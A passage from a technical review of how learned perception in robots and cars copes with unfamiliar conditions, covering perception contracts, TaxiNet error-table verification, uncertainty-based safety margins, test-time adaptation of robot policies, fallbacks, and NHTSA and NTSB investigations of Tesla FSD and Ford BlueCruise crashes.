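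A particle filter has memory, so its estimate depends on earlier images as well as the current state and environment. The theory doesn't account for this. Li and colleagues worked around it by sampling along the planned route, so that the data resembled data from a real flight. During the 20 safe flights, 93.6 per cent of the estimates lay in the contract, far more than the required 70 per cent.

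### When perception breaks the contract

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) found that estimates outside the contract can cause accidents in CARLA simulations of one car following another. The paper's method uses a contract in reverse. It predicts the set of states that could have produced the network's estimate, and the controller acts on the most dangerous of them. For example, if the network estimates a distance of 20 metres in fog but the true distance could be anything from 12 to 25 metres, the car brakes as if it were 12.

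Miao and colleagues combined three roads, three controllers and six weather conditions. The car was safe in all 54 combinations when it had perfect measurements, but only in the nine with clear weather when it used camera-based estimates. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe. In the remaining 12, they found that the true state was sometimes outside the predicted set, which had contained it in 91.2 per cent of their test data.

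A contract does not give the probability of failure once perception violates it. An engineer who needs that probability has to model how often each perception error occurs and what state it puts the system in.

### Error tables for bright and dark taxiways

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) builds such a model for TaxiNet, a network Boeing developed for an experimental system that keeps aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. The model divides the distance into five bands and the heading into three, which gives 15 states. A sixteenth state represents failure, when the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the centreline or has turned more than 35 degrees away from it.

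They then split a set of labelled images from Boeing into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet put the heading in the correct band in 91.25 per cent of the bright images but only 53.87 per cent of the dark ones. Most of the errors on dark images were in the same direction. When the aircraft was centred and straight, TaxiNet classified 499 dark images correctly and 621 as centred but turned to the same side. A controller that uses these estimates will repeatedly steer the aircraft in the same wrong direction.

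For each lighting condition, a table records how often TaxiNet returns each estimate y in each true state s. The controller and a simple model of the aircraft's motion then determine the next state, so the probability of moving from s to s′ is

P(s → s′) = Σ P(y | s)

where the sum covers the estimates y that lead the controller to take the aircraft from s to s′. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. To model a change in the light, Watson and colleagues run the bright chain for 20 steps and then the dark chain for 20, or the reverse.

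The table below gives the highest possible probability of failure over 40 steps. In each column, the aircraft starts as described with at least 90 per cent probability, and may otherwise start in any of the 15 states.

| Light in steps 1–20, then 21–40 | Starts centred and straight | Starts far to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
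| Dark, dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| Both kinds of image in one table | 30.7% | 39.9% |

The last row shows what happens if an engineer doesn't separate the bright images from the dark ones. The model then in effect picks bright or dark at random at every step, and its failure probability of 30.7 per cent is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one.

Engineers often can't predict the order of conditions. For this case, Watson and colleagues prove a rule about any sequence of scenarios, each of which is a fixed number of steps in one condition. Suppose there is a set of starting distributions from which every scenario fails with probability at most ε, and suppose that the aircraft that haven't failed by the end of a scenario are again distributed in a way that belongs to the set. Each scenario then preserves at least a share 1 − ε of the remaining aircraft, so after k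 scenarios in any order

probability of failure ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^k

For bright and dark scenarios of 20 steps each, the researchers found a suitable set with ε = 0.306. The bound is 31 per cent after one scenario, 52 after two and 84 after five. The 52 per cent is lower than the 55.1 per cent in the table because the rule allows fewer starting distributions. If the light is always bright, a set with ε = 0.01 exists, and the bound after ten scenarios is 9.6 per cent.

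Although TaxiNet is a real network, these probabilities describe a coarse model of an aircraft, and Watson and colleagues advise taking them "with a grain of salt". The model also draws an error from the table independently at every step, whereas a shadow on the taxiway that causes an error in one image will probably cause the same error in the next. An error with a probability of 10 per cent per image would occur three times in a row in 0.1 per cent of cases if the images were independent, but in up to 10 per cent if the error persists.

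The method also works when the environment changes more than the sensor readings. In a second study, a simulated race car used lidar to drive around tracks made of straight segments and turns, with a separate error table for each type. When the car started in a good position, its probability of failing was at most 6.9 per cent over four right turns and 33.8 per cent over four left turns. The researchers suggest that a clockwise track might be acceptable for this car, but not an anticlockwise one.

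### Replacing the camera with a learned model

Contracts and error tables both treat the camera and the network as a single unit. Another kind of proof analyses the network itself and replaces only the camera. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) train a second network, a decoder, to produce the camera image for any given state. The training gives more weight to pixels that affect the controller's action, and penalises the decoder if the controller responds differently to the generated image than to the original.

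Verification software can then calculate limits on all the images that a range of states could produce, on the controller's actions for those images, and on the states that follow. It repeats this for 20 steps. If the limits are too loose to determine whether the system is safe, the software divides the range of starting states and tries again.

In a CARLA braking task, a car approaches a stopped vehicle and has to stop close behind it without hitting it. After 800 seconds of computing, the method had classified 44 per cent of the starting range as definitely safe or definitely unsafe. For a simulated cart that balances a pole, the figure was 92 per cent.

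These results are proofs about a loop in which the decoder replaces the camera, and the camera itself was simulated. Over 20 steps, runs with the decoder differed from runs with the simulator's own images by an average of 4.5 per cent of the state range in the braking task, and by less than 1 per cent in three simpler tasks. If a certified run passes closer to a collision than this difference, the certificate is little evidence that the original loop is safe.

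The decoder's only input is the state, so the proof covers a single feature map. Earlier decoders also had a random input to allow for variety in the images. That input had no physical meaning, but a proof had to cover its whole range. With such a decoder, the limits on the system's safety were 1.9 to 69 times as wide. An engineer could instead add the light level as an input, which would require training images at many light levels. Geng, Li and colleagues caution that their decoder may perform poorly when lighting varies widely.

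Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, avoid a learned camera model by dividing the scene into objects, such as a cart and a pole, and calculating how each one moves and rotates in the image as the state changes. If the images really are composed this way, the resulting limits on future states hold for the actual images, not just for a learned model's imitation of them. They calculated useful limits for several time steps in three simple simulated tasks. Their equations can also include changes in brightness and contrast, but they tested only movement. A street at dusk would be much harder to divide into objects with known motions.

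### Proofs about camera movement

If a camera looks at a flat surface, geometry determines exactly how each pixel changes when the camera moves. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prove that a network's output stays the same for every camera position in a range. For each pixel, the software samples its value at several positions and draws straight lines above and below the resulting curve. It then uses a limit on the curve's slope to move the lines far enough apart that the curve must stay between them, even between samples. A second program checks whether any image between these lines could change the output.

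They tested a network that decides whether a runway is visible. The software could certify only 16 per cent of the test images for camera shifts of up to 10 centimetres, and only 1 per cent for rotations of up to 1 degree. The refitted camera in the lane-keeping example had turned further than that, by 1.7 degrees.

A failed certification doesn't prove that the network makes mistakes, because the lines also enclose images that no camera position would produce, and some checks run out of time. When Durand and colleagues tested networks that recognise traffic signs, they certified no images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, but 178 checks timed out.

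This field is still at an early stage. The camera-movement test in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) uses indoor images of 32 by 56 pixels and very small movements. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) goes beyond flat surfaces to three-dimensional scenes made of soft coloured blobs. It calculates limits on all the images that a camera could take over a continuous range of positions, and it can handle scenes with more than 750,000 blobs.

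Such limits could become part of a proof about a control loop, but the runway result covers only single images, and errors on single images do not reliably predict how a loop will behave.

### Naming, sampling and weighting the conditions

All these methods require someone to choose which environment parameters to vary. Miao and colleagues assume that experts will name the most important ones, and Watson and colleagues assume that an expert can list the possible conditions. Any parameter that nobody varies stays at its default value, and the proof holds only for that value. In the loop at the start of this section, an engineer who varied only the gain would find that every G from 0.17 to 3.5 is safe. One who varied only the offset would find that offsets of up to 0.83 are safe. A gain of 0.5 and an offset of 0.4 would each pass these separate tests, but the combination is unsafe.

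Even if the list is complete, researchers still need images for many combinations of values. A simulator can produce 40,000 pictures of a runway with any light and sun angle, but a simulated spotlight may not cause the same glare as the sun does in a real lens. At a real airport, the researchers would have to wait for each combination to occur and measure the aircraft's true position every time.

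This is harder than the sample-size formula suggests. The formula gives the same n for two parameters as for twenty because it concerns only the average over all samples. That average can hide a rare condition, just as the average collision rate hid the snowy roads. In the landing study, the glare region makes up about 3 per cent of the range of light and sun angles. DaRePC found it because, when it removes some environments, it also looks for those with large errors, which the formula doesn't require.

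The average also depends on how often each condition occurs. A contract that covers 98 per cent of estimates under a high sun and 40 per cent under a low one meets the target if a tenth of landings have a low sun, but not if half do. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee makes sense only if conditions in use have the same distribution as the samples. Watson and colleagues' rule for unknown sequences avoids part of this problem because it holds for any mixture of bright and dark periods. But the images in each table must still represent their condition, and "dark" can mean anything from an overcast afternoon to night.

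A set of safe environments is useful only if the operator can tell whether the current environment is in the set. For the landing system, the operator can work out the sun's angle from the time and the aircraft's location. A light meter could measure the ambient light, but someone would have to match its readings to the simulator's scale of 0.2 to 1.2. If the analysis had included dirt on the lens, the aircraft would also need a way to measure that before starting its approach.

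## Detecting a new environment and adapting to it

The only evidence of a new environment is often in the sensor readings. Software can use them to raise an alarm, act more cautiously, or correct the perception map for the new conditions.

### Scores for unfamiliar readings

Suppose an estimator returns w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, and both features equalled the state x in all the training data. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly, so 0.9 and 0.1 are as good as 0.3 and 0.7. If z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0 in a new environment, the first pair of weights gives an estimate of 1.8 and the second gives 0.6. The training data don't determine the estimate here, so an uncertainty score should be high.

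To find such cases with a deep ensemble, engineers train several networks, typically five, on the same data from different random starting weights and use the variance of their outputs as the score. The score is 0.36 for the two estimates above and zero for any reading with equal features. The drawback is that the robot has to run every network on every reading.

SCOD (sketching curvature for out-of-distribution detection) needs only one trained network. It uses the curvature of the training loss, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights change. In the example, changing the sum of the weights raises the loss steeply, but raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change it. SCOD stores a compressed record of the directions in which the loss rises steeply. For a new reading, it calculates how much the output would change if the weights moved in the other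 directions. At z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0, the output would change a lot, so the score is high.

Neither score measures the error itself. After the windscreen repair, a centred car produces the picture that a car 0.3 metres off centre used to produce. All five networks therefore give the same wrong answer, and SCOD also scores the picture as familiar.

### Turning a score into a safety margin

A barrier function with a margin for perception error needs an upper bound ε on that error. Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, recompute ε for every reading. They start with calibration readings from the training environment whose true states are known, and discard those with a score more than one standard deviation from the average. From the rest they take the worst ratio of error to score:

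φ = largest value of |error| / score

ε for a new reading = φ × its score

For example, if the worst case was an error of 0.2 metres at a score of 4, then φ is 0.05, and a new reading with a score of 10 gets a margin of half a metre. (The full method calculates φ separately for each component of the state and combines the results.)

The first test used a simulated model racing car with a lidar. A network estimated the distance and direction of a single obstacle from 1,080 range readings. It had trained on circles with a radius of at most half a metre, and the test obstacles were squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 metres. The ordinary controller drove straight at a goal behind the obstacle, so the safety filter had to intervene. The filter did know how large the obstacle was. With circles, a standard filter without a margin reached the goal every time. With the new shapes,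 over 1,000 runs each, the results were:

| Safety filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided | Time steps with true distance inside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% | – |
| Margin from SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% | 20.6% |
| Margin from an ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% | 70.3% |

The ensemble was slightly better at telling new shapes from circles, but its car got stuck in two thirds of the runs because its margin for distance error grew too large. In the calibration statistics, both methods allow for an average error of 16 to 18 centimetres on familiar scans. On the new shapes, SCOD's scores were about 2.5 times as high, which gives a margin of roughly 40 centimetres. The ensemble's scores were often ten times as high or more, which gives a margin of 1.8 metres. This is partly because the ensemble's score is a variance, so tripling the networks' disagreement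 makes the margin nine times as large.

The results also depend on which readings are discarded. When Yun and Azizan kept readings up to five standard deviations from the average, SCOD's φ for distance more than doubled, and only 28.3 per cent of runs reached the goal.

In the second test, a simulated four-legged robot used a camera. Its network had trained on a sphere in high-contrast scenes and was then tested on a cube in a washed-out scene that imitated fog. The standard filter's collision rate rose from 2 to 97 per cent, while neither version with a margin collided in 100 trials. The robot had no goal to reach in this test, so one that stayed still would also have avoided every collision.

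These results are empirical and not a proof, because φ comes from the training environment and a new environment can have larger errors for the same score. This happened in the lidar test, where the true distance with SCOD was outside the margin in 79 per cent of time steps. The safety theorem's assumption therefore probably failed most of the time, but the car stayed safe, perhaps because many errors were underestimates of distance, which make a car more careful. Conformal prediction has the same weakness in new environments. Even 100 trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3 per cent.

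### Unfamiliar readings that do no harm

Dimming the light hardly affected the kitchen robot's success, so a monitor that reacted to dark images would have stopped the robot unnecessarily.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports tests on a robot that closes boxes. Changing the size of the box lowered the robot's success rate from 91 to 41 per cent. A detector that compared the policy's image features with familiar ones flagged every run with a resized box, including all the successful ones. With normal boxes, it caught only a quarter of the failures, so in effect it detected new boxes rather than failures.

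Other monitors track the robot's behaviour. Sentinel, from the same work, checks whether the policy's successive plans are consistent and uses a vision-language model to monitor the robot's progress. Together the two checks caught every failure but raised false alarms in 13 per cent of successful runs. The vision-language model needs some care, because in one version it reported a failure whenever the time limit had passed, whatever the images showed.

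*OGAM* (2026) monitors which objects a policy's attention falls on. It stopped 87 to 100 per cent of failing runs and 3 to 5 per cent of successful ones, depending on the policy. The experiment changed only the wording of the instructions, not the images, so it gives little evidence about changes in light or weather. In most of the failures that the monitor did not catch, the policy attended to the right object but the gripper missed it. A slightly turned camera could easily cause failures of this kind.

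### The cost of a false alarm

Whether a 5 per cent false-alarm rate is good depends on what the robot does after an alarm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) worked this out in *RESCUE* for two policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on altered LIBERO tasks. After an alarm, the robot stopped, the scene was reset and the task started again.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set the cost of a reset at 1 and the cost of a typical successful run at 0.1. OpenVLA-OFT failed in about 14 per cent of runs, always by running out of time, and each failed run cost 0.23. A perfect detector that stopped these runs at the first step would therefore save about 3.1 per 100 runs. A false alarm costs about 1.24, for the reset and the replacement attempt, so 2.5 false alarms among the 86 successful runs, a rate of 2.9 per cent, would cancel the saving. They put this break-even rate at 2.8 to 3.3 per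 cent for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0 to 2.4 per cent for π0.5, depending on when the false alarms occur.

Real monitors did much worse than this ideal. One simple monitor counted the steps since the arm had last moved noticeably. It caught 88 per cent of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220, when most of the time was gone. The highest acceptable false-alarm rate for this monitor was 1.0 per cent, but its actual rate was 7.25 per cent, even though the researchers had set its threshold to give 5 per cent. Another monitor, which used the policy's internal features, was also set to give 5 per cent, but its false-alarm rate was 26.5 per cent on tasks held out from its tuning.

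These figures apply to a robot arm whose failures only waste time. If each failure also did damage equivalent to one reset, the same formula would allow the perfect detector to raise false alarms in about 14 per cent of successful runs. Monitoring also helps more when failures are common. On a deliberately weakened policy that failed in 34 per cent of runs, the monitor with internal features did reduce the total time lost. For a car that might hit someone, far more false alarms are acceptable, provided that it responds to them safely.

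Alarms can also come too late. The researchers restarted the simulation from saved points to estimate the robot's chance of success from each moment of a failed run. Only 14 of OpenVLA-OFT's 66 failures had any point from which simply carrying on had at least an even chance of success, and the last such point was typically at step 44. Every monitor raised most of its alarms after that point. Most alarms raised at random times also came after it, which suggests that the opportunity passed early in these tasks rather than that the monitors were unusually slow.

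### One reading, two explanations

Adaptation is harder than detection because a reading can have more than one explanation, as with the lane that appears 30 pixels to one side. Suppose z = θx, ignoring noise. A reading of z = 1 fits x = 1 and θ = 1 just as well as x = 2 and θ = 0.5, so the controller needs information beyond that reading to tell them apart.

Known dynamics can do it. In the loop x_next = 1.1x + u, multiplying both sides by θ gives

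z_next = 1.1z + θu, and so θ = (z_next − 1.1z) / u

After the controller applies u = −0.6, the next reading is 0.5 if θ = 1 and 0.8 if θ = 0.5. But the action has to be large enough. A controller that keeps the system nearly motionless uses small actions, and dividing by a small u to estimate θ magnifies any noise in the readings.

The controller must also know the effect of its action. If x_next = 1.1x + cu and c is unknown, the controller can learn only the product θc from its readings. A heavy load that halves c looks the same as a lens that halves θ. A controller that knows only the product can still bring x to zero, but it can't tell how far x is from zero on the way.

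A controller cannot detect some changes from motion alone. Let the sideways position of a car follow x_next = x + u, and let a refitted camera add a constant b, so that z = x + b. Then z_next = z + u for every value of b, because the car moves in the same way wherever it is in the lane. More driving would therefore not reveal the 0.3-metre error. To find it, the controller needs a reference object such as the bonnet, a second sensor, or a label, such as a technician's single measurement of the car's true position.

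The accelerometer that identified the position of a prosthesis wearer's arm was a second sensor of this kind. *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026) gives another example, in which a robot arm uses its failed attempts to adjust to faulty hardware. The arm adjusted less well without the readings from its joints. The drop in performance was much larger when the fault was a constant bias in the motors, which the joint readings reveal as a gap between the commanded and actual movement.

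### Predicting the robot's own actions

*Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation During Deployment* (Hansen, Jangir and colleagues, 2020) describes an early method for adapting without labels, which relies on the dynamics. The policy has an encoder, which turns images into features, and a part that chooses actions. Training adds a third part, which uses the features from before and after a movement to predict the action that caused it. The robot has a record of its actions, so it can check this prediction in any environment. In a new one, it keeps adjusting the encoder, one small step per image, to make the prediction more accurate.

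In the example with z = θx, the third part would learn that the action equals z_next − 1.1z. At θ = 0.5, it predicts −0.3 when the robot has applied −0.6. Doubling the feature removes this error and restores the correct estimate of x. In the refitted camera example, the prediction is still right, so the method would change nothing.

Hansen and colleagues tested adaptation on nine simulated control tasks with new colours, and it improved average performance on all nine. They also trained a policy in simulation to push a cube to a target, then ran it on a real arm 25 times per condition. Adaptation raised the success rate from 64 to 88 per cent on a patterned tablecloth, which also added friction, and from 72 to 84 per cent under disco lights.

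The same method made an agent perform much worse in a maze game when the maze had new textures or lighting. The table gives the average score before and after adaptation with each of two prediction tasks. In the second task, the software rotates an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the network predicts the angle. An agent that acts at random scores about −880.

| Change | Predicting actions: before | After | Predicting rotations: before | After |
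|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walls | −302 | −428 | −206 | −74 |
| Floor | −47 | −530 | −294 | −209 |
| Ceiling | 166 | −508 | 128 | 281 |
| Lights | 239 | −460 | −84 | 312 |

The averages are uncertain, often by 100 points or more, but the direction is the same in every row. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the prediction task must rely on the same features as the real task, and that predicting actions suits motor control better than it suits navigation. An engineer has to choose the prediction task in advance. A deployed robot receives no score, so it can't detect when its adaptation is making things worse.

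### Matching feature distributions

A second approach compares whole collections of features. In the example, the average of z² is θ² times the average of x². If the robot visits the same states as in training, the average of x² is known, and the robot can calculate the size of θ from its readings. It can't calculate the sign, because a mirrored camera produces the same average. The states must match those in training because a winding road that doubles the spread of x would hide a halving of θ.

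*Invariance Through Inference* (Yoneda, Yang and colleagues, 2021) deals with the second problem by having the robot move at random in both environments, so that it visits similar states. A second network learns to tell the new features from the old ones, and the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. To rule out a wrong pairing, such as the mirror image, the method also penalizes features that don't move as the dynamics learned in training predict.

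A real robot arm had learned in simulation to reach for a red disc. Adaptation raised its success rate over 20 attempts from 15 to 90 per cent. Without it, the arm moved to the edge of the table every time. The gains were smaller in simulation, where one policy's average score over nine tasks with a new background rose from 213 to 425, compared with 835 in its original environment. The action-prediction method of Hansen and colleagues reached 279 in the same test.

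Removing the penalty based on dynamics barely changed the results, so wrong pairings were evidently rare in these tasks. Using the penalty alone lowered the average score from 228 to 176 with new backgrounds and from 234 to 117 with new colours. Yoneda and colleagues think the new features were so unlike the old ones that the dynamics model was working with unfamiliar inputs, and its corrections were in the wrong direction.

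A robot arm above an empty table can collect data by moving at random, but a car can't. Using data from ordinary driving instead requires assuming that the new roads are like the old ones.

### Small corrections from one demonstration

Labels remove most of the ambiguity, and it turns out that a robot may need very few. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, moved the camera of a simulated robot controlled by π0.5 and gave it one human demonstration of each task from the new viewpoint. They then corrected only the image features and left the rest of the model as it was. Their simplest correction gives every feature its own gain and offset:

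corrected feature = (1 + γ) × feature + β

π0.5 has 2,048 features per image patch, so this adds 4,096 adjustable numbers. A larger version also makes limited changes to the layers of the image encoder. The table compares both with LoRA, a standard method that makes such changes throughout the model.

| Correction | Adjustable parameters | Success with new camera views |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 48.5% |
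| Gain and offset per feature | about 4,000 | 87.1% |
| Limited changes to the image encoder | 4.7 million | 90.8% |
| LoRA throughout the model | 467 million | 90.3% |

The half-point difference between the last two is too small to matter, but the encoder correction uses a hundredth of the parameters. The success of such a small correction is good evidence that the policy could still do the tasks and that moving the camera had mostly disturbed its features in a simple way. With new lighting, textures or image noise, π0.5 already succeeded in 93 to 96 per cent of runs without a correction, and the encoder correction added about one percentage point. The researchers also report consistent success with a real arm on five tasks, such as stacking blocks and closing a microwave door.

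The wrong kind of small correction can lower performance. Li and colleagues also tried adding learned prompt tokens, with 131,000 parameters, to the model's input. With these tokens, the model averaged 75.1 per cent over the four kinds of change. They describe this as a modest improvement, but the uncorrected model averages 83.6 per cent on the same benchmark.

The paper's theorem doesn't quite explain why a gain and an offset are enough. It assumes that the correction brings every new feature close to the average feature of the old environment. If that were literally true, the policy would receive almost the same features in every state and would always do the same thing. The theorem should instead assume that each corrected feature is close to the one the old camera would have produced in the same state, but the experiments support this only indirectly.

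Each correction also applies to only one camera position. If someone bumps the camera again, the robot has to detect that it needs another demonstration.

### A plan from before the change

If the environment changes in the middle of a task, the robot can also use the fact that the state can't change as abruptly as the light. If z drops from 1 to 0.5 between two readings and x can't have halved in that time, then θ has halved.

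Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution*, apply this idea to policies that plan many actions ahead. SmolVLA, a small robot policy, predicts 50 actions, carries out 8 and then makes a new plan. The 42 unused actions cover the same period as the start of the new plan. If the image has suddenly blurred, the unused actions were still predicted from a clear one. The robot adjusts 2,560 parameters to bring its new plan closer to the old one and keeps the adjustment for later plans.

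In simulation, five kinds of blur and fog began partway through each task. Adaptation raised the average success rate of SmolVLA from 43.9 to 53.2 per cent, and of a larger model, GR00T N1.7, from 58.7 to 66.0 per cent. On a real arm, with the lights switched off or a mesh over one camera, average progress through the task rose from 0.51 to 0.62, where 1 means a completed task.

The control experiments confirm that the useful information comes from a clearer plan made earlier in the same run. When the robot used its own current prediction as the target, average success fell slightly below that of the unadapted policy for both models. A plan from another run of the same task didn't help either. When the image was blurred from the start, so there was no clear plan to use, adaptation made almost no difference. Dusk would be difficult for the same reason. The method did help when blur built up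 over eight plans, but when light fades over half an hour, the previous plan is made in nearly the same light as the current one.

A detector starts the adaptation when the image features change abruptly between two plans. It performs poorly compared with the monitors described above. It gave false alarms in 26.5 per cent of undisturbed runs with SmolVLA and 12.5 per cent with GR00T, and with GR00T it missed the disturbance in about a quarter of disturbed runs, mostly those with motion blur or fog. The unnecessary adjustments changed the success rate in undisturbed runs by no more than a percentage point, but they cause delays because the robot waits during the computation. On a data-centre processor, SmolVLA took 0.56 seconds to compute a plan with an update and 0.13 seconds without one.

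### When adaptation makes control worse

An update can damage a working policy. Lee and colleagues also tested ActMAD, an existing method that keeps the statistics of a network's internal signals close to their normal values. With the step size that suited SmolVLA, GR00T failed in every undisturbed run, so Lee and colleagues had to make the steps a hundred times smaller for GR00T.

Several other 2026 studies found similar problems when the dynamics changed instead of the images. *RoboAda* (2026) compares its own method with seven others for adapting a robot policy to weakened motors and added loads. When nothing was wrong with the robot, only two of the eight methods kept the original policy's success rate of 95 per cent. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026), off-the-shelf methods failed when a walking robot encountered rocky ground. The paper's own method adapts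 the policy towards actions that a second network rates highly. It warns that these ratings can be overconfident in unfamiliar conditions, so relying on them too heavily leads the robot to choose poor actions.

In *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, Zhao (2026) made the torso of a simulated walker three or five times as heavy. A simple detector separated the changed walkers from the normal one almost perfectly, but its output did not indicate how the legs should move. Retraining the controller on the heavier body lowered its score with the normal body by 20 points in one set of tests and 50 in another, and a learned correction applied in all conditions lowered it by 410. Zhao then kept the original controller and added a separate correction for each weight, active only when the detector detected a heavier body. These corrections did not significantly lower the score with the normal body.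 They raised the score with the heavier bodies by 5 to 8 points, from about 26, but the walker still hardly walked.

Keeping the original policy and switching corrections on and off is also appealing for sensors, because the old environment often returns, as when day follows night.

### Slowing down, handing over and stopping

If the software can neither rely on its perception nor repair it, it needs a fallback, and the simplest is to slow down. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared takes 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and 10 metres from half that speed. If fog hides obstacles beyond 30 metres, only the slower car can stop in time. A larger margin in a barrier function also slows the robot. At 2 metres from a wall, it can approach at up to 0.85 metres per second with a margin of 0.3 metres, but only 0.1 metres per second with the ensemble's margin of 1.8 metres. However,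 a slow car on a fast road may be hit from behind, and slowing down does not correct a constant offset.

Handing control to a human takes time. If a driver needs five seconds to look up and take the wheel, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels another 100 metres, and it must steer itself using perception it has just flagged as unreliable. In thick fog, the driver may also have trouble seeing.

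A car must keep steering while it stops. Suppose the camera fails completely and the car brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, taking ten seconds and 100 metres to stop. On a straight road, it can hold its heading with a gyroscope. With the drift of 0.02 degrees per second from the earlier example, it ends up about 12 centimetres to one side. But if its last heading estimate was wrong by one degree, it ends up 1.7 metres to the side, which can put it in the next lane. The alarm therefore has to come before the estimates have gone far wrong. Even if the car stops within its lane, it is still an obstacle for the traffic behind it in the same fog. Pulling over to the hard shoulder would be better if the car can find it.

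Doing nothing can't serve as a fallback for an unstable system, such as the loop x_next = 1.1x + u. A drone has to keep flying until it lands, and a walking robot that freezes mid-stride falls over.

Even a recovery routine that looks harmless needs testing with the particular policy that will use it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tried a fixed script in which the arm pauses, in some cases puts down what it is holding, backs away and then tries again. Of 66 failures with OpenVLA-OFT, 14 had a point from which the robot could still recover without the script, and 33 had one with it. With π0.5, the number was 25 of 55 either way. With two weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT, the script reduced the number from 50 to 43 of 51 failures and from 51 to 41 of 87, so it was often better to let the robot carry on.

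## Deployed vehicles in conditions their data did not cover

In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a defect investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but a driver must supervise it at all times.

FSD relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began to drop radar from its cars in mid-2021 and introduced a "degradation detection" system as part of the change. Much like the monitors in the previous section, this software is meant to detect when the camera images aren't clear enough and warn the driver. The investigation is mainly about whether it does so in time.

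### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the agency had identified nine crashes by March 2026. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

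Tesla started work on an improved detector on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla has also said that "direct photon counting" eliminates the effect of glare, which apparently means using the camera chip's raw output before the usual image processing. This could recover detail that the processing discards, but not detail that the chip never recorded because it was saturated.

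The agency then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes this as the last investigative step before NHTSA either closes the case or seeks a recall. The case had covered 2.4 million vehicles, and NHTSA (2026) lists 3,203,754 in the new file. Just Auto reports that the agency is examining six more crashes that may be connected. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described the analysis as ongoing.

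These findings are good evidence that the detector failed, but they don't show why the cameras missed the vehicles ahead. The fog may have removed the information from the image, in which case more training data would not have helped. Or the vehicles may still have been visible in the image, and a network trained on more fog would have found them. The driver's attention also matters, since a driver watching the road might have braked.

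Tesla's answers to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with a reply due by 12 August, could narrow this down. The agency asked for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and for the number of training, validation and test examples that show fog, glare or dust. The second question covers only two versions of the failsafe software that detects poor visibility, not the network that drives the car, so even a complete answer would not show how well the driving network's data covered fog.

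A crash rate for conditions such as fog would also be hard to calculate, because NHTSA requested monthly mileage for each driving mode but not for each kind of weather. The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

Some of NHTSA's questions concern the trade-off between missed detections and false alarms. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and what Tesla gave up when it reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility. A less intrusive alert annoys drivers less the many times nothing is wrong, but a driver who is looking elsewhere can miss it.

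### Ford and stationary cars at night

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary cars on American highways at more than 70 mph, killing three people. Both crashes happened at night in clear, dry weather. Both cars were using BlueCruise, which combines a camera with radar and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to keep watching the road.

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) includes unusually detailed sensor records from the second crash, in Philadelphia. The camera system detected no threat. The software that combines camera and radar data detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, from about 13 metres away, but with too little confidence to trigger emergency braking. The investigators think this detection probably came from the radar.

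The adaptive cruise control would not have braked even with perfect detection. Ford designed it to ignore stationary vehicles above 65 mph, according to the NTSB, or at 62 mph and above, according to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025). At long range the sensors can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge supports for stopped cars, and sudden braking for an overpass endangers the traffic behind. Emergency braking is a separate system without this cut-off, but it requires high-confidence detection from the camera and radar together.

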